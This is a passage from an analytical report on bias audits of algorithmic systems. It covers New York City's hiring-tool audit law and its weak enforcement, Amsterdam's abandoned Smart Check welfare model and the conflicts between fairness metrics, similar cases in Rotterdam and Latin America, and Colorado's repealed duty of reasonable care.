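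Wright and colleagues had earlier reported much better numbers, with 96% of the 386 impact ratios they collected above 0.8. The findings are compatible because the 96% is a share of ratios, while the 53% is a share of audits with at least one low ratio. If an audit reported twenty ratios and each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, it would include at least one low ratio about 56% of the time. Real ratios within an audit aren't independent, but the calculation is a good reason not to read the 53% as meaning that half of these tools discriminate. Some of the low ratios probably also come from very small groups.

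By definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed one, but 54% of audits reported at least one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which group to use as the comparison. Two of the tools, a plagiarism detector and an image analysis system from the testing company HackerRank, flag suspected cheating, so a high "selection rate" disadvantages the group. Gerchick and colleagues left those two out of their calculations.

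A larger problem is where the data came from. Three quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants. The law lets auditors pool this data across employers that use the same tool. An employer that has used the tool must contribute its own records to rely on a pooled audit, but one that has never used it can rely entirely on other companies' records. Pooling gives larger samples, which helps with small groups. But it also mixes employers that recruit for different jobs and set different passing scores, so good results elsewhere can hide one employer's bad results. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the report.

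The researchers also noticed identical results in different employers' reports. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of tools from the video interviewing company HireVue, and these audits seemed likely to include results from the same analyses. This may be lawful under the pooling rule, but a job applicant comparing two of these employers might think their audits were independent tests.

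Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit. The researchers could not identify the type of data in the remaining 9%. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to one whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. Such data contain no information about how the tool treats people.

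Auditors and vendors still made confident claims. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the team found no published audit in which that auditor failed anyone.

### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Applicants often decline to state their sex or race, or the employer never asks. In 83% of the audits, auditors reported that this information was missing for some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The published ratios exclude applicants whose information is missing.

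Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference that could make. Take a group with *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and suppose there are *x* applicants of unknown background. If all *x* belonged to the group, its selection rate would be lowest if the tool had rejected every one of them, and highest if it had selected every one:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

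Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. In the table, the men's rate stays at 50%, as it does in the researchers' method.

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Women selected | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
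| Left out, as in a published audit | 45 of 100 | 45% | 0.90 |
| All women, all rejected | 45 of 150 | 30% | 0.60 |
| All women, all selected | 95 of 150 | 63% | 1.27 |
| Half women, all of those rejected | 45 of 125 | 36% | 0.72 |
| Half women, all of those selected | 70 of 125 | 56% | 1.12 |

The employer would publish a ratio of 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.60, well below the threshold, or as high as 1.27, which would mean women did better than men. If some of the unknown applicants were men, the men's rate would change too, and the possible range would widen to about 0.59 to 1.41.

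Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants had unknown demographics, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8 when Gerchick and colleagues assigned all of those applicants to one group. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, as in the last two rows of the table. They doubt that this milder assumption is realistic either, because research on demographic data in employment suggests that people who withhold it differ from people who give it.

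Both percentages measure how often the auditor's data could not rule out a ratio below 0.8, not how many tools are biased. A tool reaches the lower bound only if it rejects every unknown member of the group, which is improbable in any pool of reasonable size. Being unable to rule out such low ratios is still a serious defect in a law whose main product is a published ratio.

Part of this problem would be easy to fix, because the employer knows how many of the 50 unknown applicants the tool selected, even though it doesn't know their sex. If the tool had selected 20, and all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 65 of 150 and the ratio 0.87. The employer still wouldn't know how many were women, but it could rule out the cases in which the tool rejected or selected all 50. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate for unknown applicants, which the law does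 not require. Auditors can't guess applicants' backgrounds, because the department bars them from using "imputed or inferred" data. The ban has some merit, since guessing race from a name or postcode introduces its own errors.

In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used US census data to simulate audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels but a different random seed and a different sample of rows changed it in 54%. Auditors who choose between fixes should take that result seriously. It does little to show that missing data is a smaller problem for New York's ratios, because Tomar hid the labels only from the methods for correcting the model and kept them all for measuring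 the outcome, which is the stage where New York's auditors lack them.

Auditors may omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders make up well under 0.1% of the city's population and American Indians and Alaska Natives about 0.2%, so an auditor can nearly always leave them out. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) argues for abolishing the rule. Both authors work for Eticas.ai, a company that sells these audits. But a ratio based on four people means very little, and Gerchick and colleagues found that even a few applicants whose demographics are unknown could push the ratios for these groups to almost any value. Combining several years of data for the smallest groups might work better than either omitting them or publishing unreliable ratios.

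### Employers that published nothing

Everything so far concerns employers that posted an audit. To find out how many did, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The students found no posted audit for some 95% of employers, but the researchers argue that nobody can know how many of these were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use a hiring tool, or might use one but have decided that a person's judgement carries more weight. It might be waiting for an auditor, or have put the report somewhere the students didn't look. It might also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. The public cannot tell these cases apart and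 so can count only the employers that comply, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

If employers with bad results are more likely to decide that the law doesn't cover them, the ratios in published audits will be better than those for hiring tools in general. Wright and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the high ratios they saw. Employers with bad results have an incentive not to publish them, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost much more than the city's fines.

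A New York employer that decides its hiring tool is not covered doesn't have to tell anyone. US agencies that drop the "high-impact" label create a similar gap in the record, but they still have to publish an inventory of their AI uses.

### How the city checked

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head told a council committee that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had not received a significant number of complaints. She described its approach as "education-first".

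The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and gave strong reasons to doubt that few complaints meant few violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) and Timko and Schmidt's post *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describe the resulting report of December 2025. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducted many of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied. Both firms sell compliance services, so both gain if employers expect tougher enforcement, but their accounts agree on the main findings.

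The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline and tried to complain about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. One caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department's website did not clearly explain how to complain about a hiring tool, and its staff had not looked into why they received so few complaints. Applicants would also struggle to know they had something to complain about, since the employer may never have told them that software scored their application.

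The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these, and several could belong to one company. Even so, the difference is too large to be explained by the Comptroller's staff being stricter. According to DLA Piper, the department didn't use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have.

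The names of the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with audits online. Reviewing these companies could therefore reveal a bad audit, but not an employer that had skipped the audit altogether. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

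The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, track annual audits and consult technical experts. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had listed. It argued that its resources were limited and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second argument is weak because the department had relied mostly on complaints for evidence, and its system had lost some of them.

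No fine or confirmed change to the audit rules is known for 2026. The council did pass a related measure, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which requires the city to study how such tools affect its own employees. It does not change Local Law 144.

### What the audit leaves out by design

Some gaps would remain even with better enforcement, because the law only requires auditors to count people by sex and race. A tool could reject every applicant over 55, or everyone whose disability slows their typing, without changing the required figures. According to Wright and colleagues, the first algorithmic hiring case that the EEOC settled, in 2023, concerned software that automatically screened out older applicants.

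The city's rules also don't require anyone to check whether a tool's scores predict who can do the job. A tool that scored candidates at random would produce nearly ideal impact ratios in a large sample, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to good candidates. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino make the general point that equal selection rates do not show that a model evaluates qualifications accurately.

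For tools that give scores, the audit also does not account for the employer's cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The published impact ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 14 men and six women, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities at every point in the range of scores, which would reveal this larger disparity.

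The required figures cover only the tool's output, so they don't show who received an offer. A manager may pick only men from an even-handed shortlist, or an employer may have advertised the job where few women would see it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino have found in their work as auditors that technical choices made before the model runs, and human choices made afterwards, can change the outcome significantly.

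An impact ratio cannot show why two groups fared differently. A low ratio might arise because the tool penalises names common among Black applicants, or because the two groups in that applicant pool had different experience. Researchers can separate these explanations by submitting the same application twice with only the name changed. If the decision flips, the name alone caused it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that make such decisions, uses this method alongside impact ratios. However, invented applications may not resemble the ones an employer receives. The paper presents the benchmark as a screen to run before deployment, not as a replacement for an audit on real applicants.

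### The case for publishing the figures anyway

Defenders of the law can reply that most of these defects are public knowledge only because employers had to publish something. Gerchick and colleagues learned from the published documents that auditors had used random scores, and they released their data so that others can repeat the analysis as new audits appear. The Comptroller's staff could recheck 32 cases only because researchers had compiled the lists of companies that the department reviewed. Canada's published questionnaires don't allow this kind of scrutiny, because a government department can answer that it has tested for bias without giving a result.

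The figures may also matter more in court than to the department. In December 2025 New York State amended its Human Rights Law to recognise expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, even if nobody intended to discriminate. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns employers about the risk of using a hiring tool when data shows such an effect. An employer in that position would face much the same questions about business necessity and fairer alternatives as under Title VII. The state law partly makes up for the audits' lack of a pass mark, at a time when the federal government has told its agencies to give such cases low priority.

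This is a good argument for publication in general but a weaker one for this law. Outsiders have exposed bad audits, but they could seldom tell whether a particular employer's tool treats people unfairly, which is what an applicant would want to know. The threat of lawsuits also discourages disclosure as long as employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The more damaging a published ratio could be in court, the more tempted an employer is to conclude that the tool was only one factor among several and therefore not covered.

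Two proposals would help without changing what auditors measure. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the city before using a covered tool, and that the city keep every audit on one public page. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators randomly pick a small share of audited systems and run them with the developer and the auditor, to confirm that the data came from the real product. That check would quickly expose an audit built on random numbers. Both proposals need staff with technical skills, and Mayuga testified that her department lacked expertise and that the administration that passed the law gave it no new resources to compensate.

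## Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built the Smart Check algorithm to pick out welfare applications likely to contain errors. Because the city investigated the applications the algorithm flagged, it could count false positives, which New York's auditors of hiring tools rarely can. The city was both provider and deployer. It tested the system for bias, corrected it, tried it on live applications in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

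Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, reanalysed the system with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. European privacy law barred the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group. This arrangement requires some trust in the city, and staff could not exactly reproduce all of their earlier results. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

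### Fewer investigations, better chosen

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

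The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first selection. It was meant to send fewer people to investigators, with a larger share of them having errors in their applications. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping claimants out of debt, since they have to pay back any excess benefits. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

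The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged applicants for investigation if they scored above 0.56. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions are easier to trace than those of most machine-learning systems. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They had planned to use year of birth, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected that this was discriminatory. The council's advice led to the removal of such variables, according to openresearch.amsterdam, which published the city's account of the project.

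The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If staff had been quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the model would probably reproduce that bias, and its biased predictions would be scored as correct in a test against the same labels.

### The trial without consequences

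The city first ran the model in a "pre-pilot" on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, with no effect on the applicants. The city had to define equal treatment for this test, and the choice of definition made a large difference. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of equal treatment for the first model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
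|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags in the group (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth because flags against them were more often mistaken.

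The city chose the false positive share because it wanted each group to carry an equal burden of unjustified investigations. It thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

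The city also measured its caseworkers' errors in the same way, which few organisations do before they automate a task. Those errors fell more often on women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern. Without this comparison, the city could not have known whether the model was fairer than the process it was replacing. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

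To correct it, the developers reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the association between non-Western nationality and a positive label. After retraining, the false positive shares of the Western and non-Western groups were almost equal, and the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests.

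The correction worsened disparities that the city's chosen measure did not capture. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than non-parents, and the correction widened that gap.

### Why the measures cannot all agree

These conflicts are partly a matter of arithmetic. A group's base rate is the share of its members who really merit investigation. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and the detection rate is the share of cases meriting investigation that the model flags. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that these three quantities fix the false positive rate:

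false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × detection rate

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and detection rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no wrong flags or detects no true cases. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score cannot mean the same probability in both groups while also giving innocent people the same average score in both groups and guilty people the same average score in both groups.

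The table below uses hypothetical numbers. In group A, 50 of 100 people merit investigation, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. The model correctly flags 80% of these people in each group. The last three columns show group B with different numbers of wrong flags, each chosen to match group A on one measure.

| | Group A | Group B, matching false discovery rate | Group B, matching false positive rate | Group B, matching false positive share |
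|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit investigation | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 20% | **20%** | 50% | 38% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 20% | 5% | **20%** | 12.5% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 10% | 4% | 16% | **10%** |

Each version of the model is fair to group B on one measure and unequal on the other two. Someone in group B who has done nothing wrong would prefer the first version. An official who wants both groups to receive the same number of needless home visits would choose the last version, although it means adding wrong flags in group B or removing them in group A.

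Amsterdam's figures fit the pattern. They imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation. If precision and detection rates were equal for both groups, that difference alone would make the non-Dutch false positive rate about 1.7 times the Dutch one, roughly the gap in the figures. The difference does not excuse the gap, because those percentages come from staff judgements and may reflect harsher treatment of non-Dutch applicants.

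Mathematically, an imperfect model cannot equalise all the measures of bias when base rates differ between groups. Lighthouse Reports makthe stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another, but a more accurate model might narrow several gaps at once. Amsterdam's developers changed the weights on the same data, which limited their ability to do this.

### What happened with live applications

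The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but city sources say it began in April. The corrected model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation.

The bias reversed direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It also led to more investigations, and the applications it flagged were about as likely to merit investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. The city had wanted fewer investigations and more accurate flagging.

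The city's evaluation was more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Part of the disagreement may come from the lack of a clear comparison between the model and caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could not compare the two on the same applicants. The journalists' account of performance is easier to check because they published their data and code.

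"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference of about 22%. If the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the applicants may have changed since 2021, or some of the reversal may have been noise. A pilot of this size could not easily distinguish between these explanations.

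Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot instead, and the city council backed him the following April. Groot Wassink required evidence that the model did not discriminate before the pilot could continue. In the audits that Cen and Alur describe, the burden of proof can instead fall on whoever claims that a model discriminates.

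*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, was last changed in September 2025 and lists the system as out of use. It still includes the earlier, optimistic claims that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do.

### From half the cases to seven in a hundred

Much of the over-flagging comes from the training data. More than half of the past investigations were labelled "investigation-worthy", because staff had already selected those people as suspicious. Among ordinary applicants, caseworkers flagged only about 7%. A model trained on the past investigations will tend to score ordinary applicants too high, so too many of them exceed the 0.56 threshold.

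A change in the mix of applications does damage even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a model catches half of the applications that merit investigation and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, roughly as the first model did.

| | Training data | Ordinary applications |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Merit investigation | 500 | 70 |
| Correctly flagged | 250 | 35 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 279 |
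| Share of flags that are right | 63% | 11% |

The pilot did not go this badly, since its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. The 7% is also only a rough estimate of the share of applications with real problems, because caseworkers flagged some people wrongly and presumably missed others. But in general, when what a model is meant to detect becomes rarer, a larger share of its flags are wrong.

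Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the over-flagging by raising the threshold. It found the reversed bias harder to explain, and a higher threshold would not necessarily have removed it.

Testing before use revealed the first model's bias against migrants and men, as well as the caseworkers' own bias. Only the pilot showed that the corrected model flagged too many people, chose them no better than caseworkers did, and might disadvantage women and Dutch nationals. During the pilot, some applicants were investigated who should not have been. The EU's rules require monitoring after release partly because problems can emerge this late.

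The problem with parents belongs in neither group. The city had the data to find it before the pilot, but a spokesperson confirmed that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. The problem emerged because outsiders asked for the figures.

### Whether to score applicants at all

The Participation Council objected to the project long before the pilot. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and after two more meetings the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. The city changed some variables in response but continued the project.

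Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, agreed with the council. He acknowledged that Amsterdam had done everything that guidance on responsible AI recommends, including bias tests and a human rights assessment, but thought it had still gone ahead with a bad idea. He doubted that it was legitimate to use past data to judge what citizens would do in future. He also warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular postcode. Testing every such combination quickly becomes impossible because the groups get too small. Five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 combinations, which in a pilot of 1,600 people leaves an average of 50 in each.

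Officials replied that the alternative to Smart Check was a caseworker, and the city's own tests had shown that caseworkers were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping the pilot meant going back to relying on caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare work but has postponed it several times. In an October 2023 letter about algorithms more broadly, the City of Amsterdam (2023) argued that giving them up altogether was neither possible nor desirable. De Koning also doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved, because he thought the group was too emotional about the benefits system.

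The comparison with caseworkers is a good answer to people who object to Smart Check only because it was biased. It is less persuasive against the council. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the existing process discriminated, but her group thought the city was working on the wrong problem and wanted it to deal with living costs and the paperwork claimants have to keep up with. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

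Comparing error rates could not have settled this dispute, because a bias test does not assess whether a system's purpose is justified. Even if wrongful investigations were distributed perfectly evenly, the city would still have to decide whether it should profile applicants to find a few errors. The human rights assessment was a better place to raise that question, but it did not stop the project. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, complained that officials told councillors about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin and did not ask them to vote on it. By the end, the city had spent an estimated €500,000 on development and €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

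### Rotterdam's unused test

Amsterdam's failure is well documented because the city looked for it. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a comparable model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank some 30,000 people already receiving welfare. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The code included a script for checking whether the model flagged people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often, but Rotterdam confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used the script.

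Rotterdam says that similar internal assessments later uncovered bias that it could not remove, and that it suspended the model for this reason. According to a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center, a critical outside ethical review commissioned by the Dutch government also preceded the suspension. Rotterdam therefore examined the system only after using it for years on people who depended on welfare. In September 2023 the City of Rotterdam (2023) denied that it was working on a new version.

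The journalists ran their own tests by copying the training records and changing one characteristic at a time. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag a woman as a man, and about 2.2 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people who spoke it well. The tests show that these characteristics influenced the score, but the journalists could not measure how often the flags were wrong because Rotterdam withheld the outcomes of the investigations.

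Rotterdam's data had the same imbalance as Amsterdam's. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. The training data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative data set would have included about 880, even though age affected the score more than any other variable. The city could have used the random sample to see that its training data did not resemble its claimants. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random.

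France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its own welfare model for bias.

### Children whom the records miss

Smart Check's designers worried about people whom the model flagged too often. When a system is meant to direct help, overlooking someone may be the worse mistake. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes such a system, a national model in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children for risk. Each month, it suggests alerts to local childhood offices in pilot areas for children in the top 5% of scores. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, audited the model in 2019 and 2020.

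The auditors found that the model predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separates them from their family, rather than whether the child would be harmed. Its developers had tried five measurable stand-ins for harm and picked this one because the model could predict it best. Many abused or neglected children never enter such a programme, because some areas lack places, a judge may decide against separation, or the case never reaches the child protection agency. The model therefore directs caseworkers towards children who resemble past cases, and it may give a low score to a child whom the agency has always overlooked.

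Migrant children may be among those missed. Many have no national identification number, so they are probably absent from much of the data, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard consider them the group most plausibly at greater risk. The model classed children with national citizenship as high-risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children, which by Amsterdam's standard would look like lenient treatment of foreigners. The auditors also found that the model scored children aged 16 and 17 and children without information about their parents. The developers had excluded both groups from training and testing, so no accuracy figure from those tests could apply to them.

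The official performance figure did not show other misses. The model scored 0.94 on a common measure of how well it ranks children who will be separated above those who won't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. At the alert threshold, however, it caught only 73% of the children whom the authorities later separated. Separation is also rare, affecting about three in every 1,000 children. Flagging the top 5% of 10,000 children would produce 500 alerts, covering about 22 of the 30 children who will be separated and 478 who won't. Some of those 478 may well need support, but a caseworker who hears "94%" would expect quite different results.

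The developers had excluded indigenous status from the model, as Amsterdam had excluded nationality, but indigenous children still received higher predicted risk than others. The auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only, so that staff could monitor such gaps without using the information in the score.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the account comes from the auditors and confidentiality prevents them from naming the country. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. The auditors do not know whether anyone adopted their recommendations, and they assume the model is still scoring children.

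## Colorado's duty of reasonable care, repealed before it took effect

Amsterdam's bias analysis missed parents because they were not on its list of groups to compare. Any law that prescribes what to measure can fail in the same way. The Colorado General Assembly tried to avoid this with *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which would have given companies a general duty to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems, in addition to the usual documentation requirements. The legislature repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect.

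### What the 2024 act required

The act covered AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in, consequential decisions about education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could change the result. An employer that gives a CV score only a third of the weight in a hiring decision can avoid New York City's audit, but Colorado's act would probably have covered that employer.

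The duty covered "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. Besides sex and race, the categories New York's auditors use, Colorado's list included age, disability, religion, limited proficiency in English, reproductive health and veteran status, along with any other class that state or federal law protects.

Providers, which the act called developers, had to use reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of discrimination from the uses they intended and contracted for. Deployers owed similar care. Developers also had to tell their customers about the system's limits and how they had tested it for performance and discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, notify people before using the system on them, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal. A developer or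 deployer that discovered its system had caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the state attorney general.

The deployer also had to complete an impact assessment when it began using a system, repeat it every year, and update it within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to analyse foreseeable discrimination and list "any metrics used" to evaluate the system, but the act specified no metric and set no pass mark. The deployer separately had to check each year that the system was not causing discrimination. This would have been hard to do without counting outcomes, but the act left the method to the deployer. The attorney general could demand the assessments, but the public had no right to see them.

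A company that complied with these duties would have earned a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, leaving the attorney general to prove otherwise. Selbst feared that judges would treat compliance structures as evidence of compliance, and the presumption came close to writing that into law. But it would also have given companies a reason to keep records, which he thought discrimination law did not do.

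Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A rejected applicant could still sue under older discrimination laws, but the act's presumption did not apply there. The act also gave companies a defence if they found and fixed a violation through testing, user feedback or internal review while following a recognised risk framework. New York's law has no such defence, and an employer that finds an unfavourable impact ratio must publish it or stop using the tool.

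### How a court judges reasonable care

Reasonable care is the standard that courts use in negligence cases. Its best-known formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution when

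B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the useful comparison is between what a precaution costs and how much expected harm it prevents.

Suppose a hiring tool has a 5% chance of having a hidden flaw that would make it unlawfully reject 2% of applicants, costing each of them $5,000 in wages. A bias test costs $30,000 and, if the flaw exists, has an 80% chance of catching it early enough to fix it.

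| | Large employer | Small employer | Vendor with 500 small customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants a year | 20,000 | 200 | 100,000 |
| Loss if the tool has the flaw | $2,000,000 | $20,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Expected loss, at a 5% chance | $100,000 | $1,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss that the test prevents | $80,000 | $800 | $400,000 |
| Cost of the test | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Does reasonable care require the test? | Yes | No | Yes |

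Although both employers use the same tool, only the large one has a duty to its applicants to test it. The vendor also has a duty to test it, because a single test protects the applicants of all 500 customers. By a similar logic, Colorado's act excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the annual assessment if they used the system as intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed on an adequate assessment from the developer.

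The result depends heavily on P, the chance of a flaw, which nobody knows before someone tests the tool. If P were 1%, the large employer's test would prevent only $16,000 of expected loss, and reasonable care would not require it. A company that would rather not test therefore has a reason to guess low. The guess matters much less for precautions that take little effort. An employer that already holds its applicants' demographic data can calculate selection rates in an afternoon, and even a small risk would justify that.

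Some people will also object that the formula implies a company may leave some discrimination undiscovered when finding it costs more than the victims would lose. $5,000 in wages does not capture what is wrong with rejecting someone for their race. Colorado's act did not require courts to use Hand's formula, and a judge might have asked instead what a prudent company in that industry would do, but the act was repealed before any judge had to choose.

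### From reservations to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations on 17 May 2024 and, according to National Law Review, asked lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. In his letter, he objected that the act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, whereas discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct. His description of discrimination law was only partly right, because US employment law has long covered practices with unjustified discriminatory effects. He also worried that a complicated set of duties in one state would burden technology companies there.

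The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it with a law whose main duties take effect on 1 January 2027.

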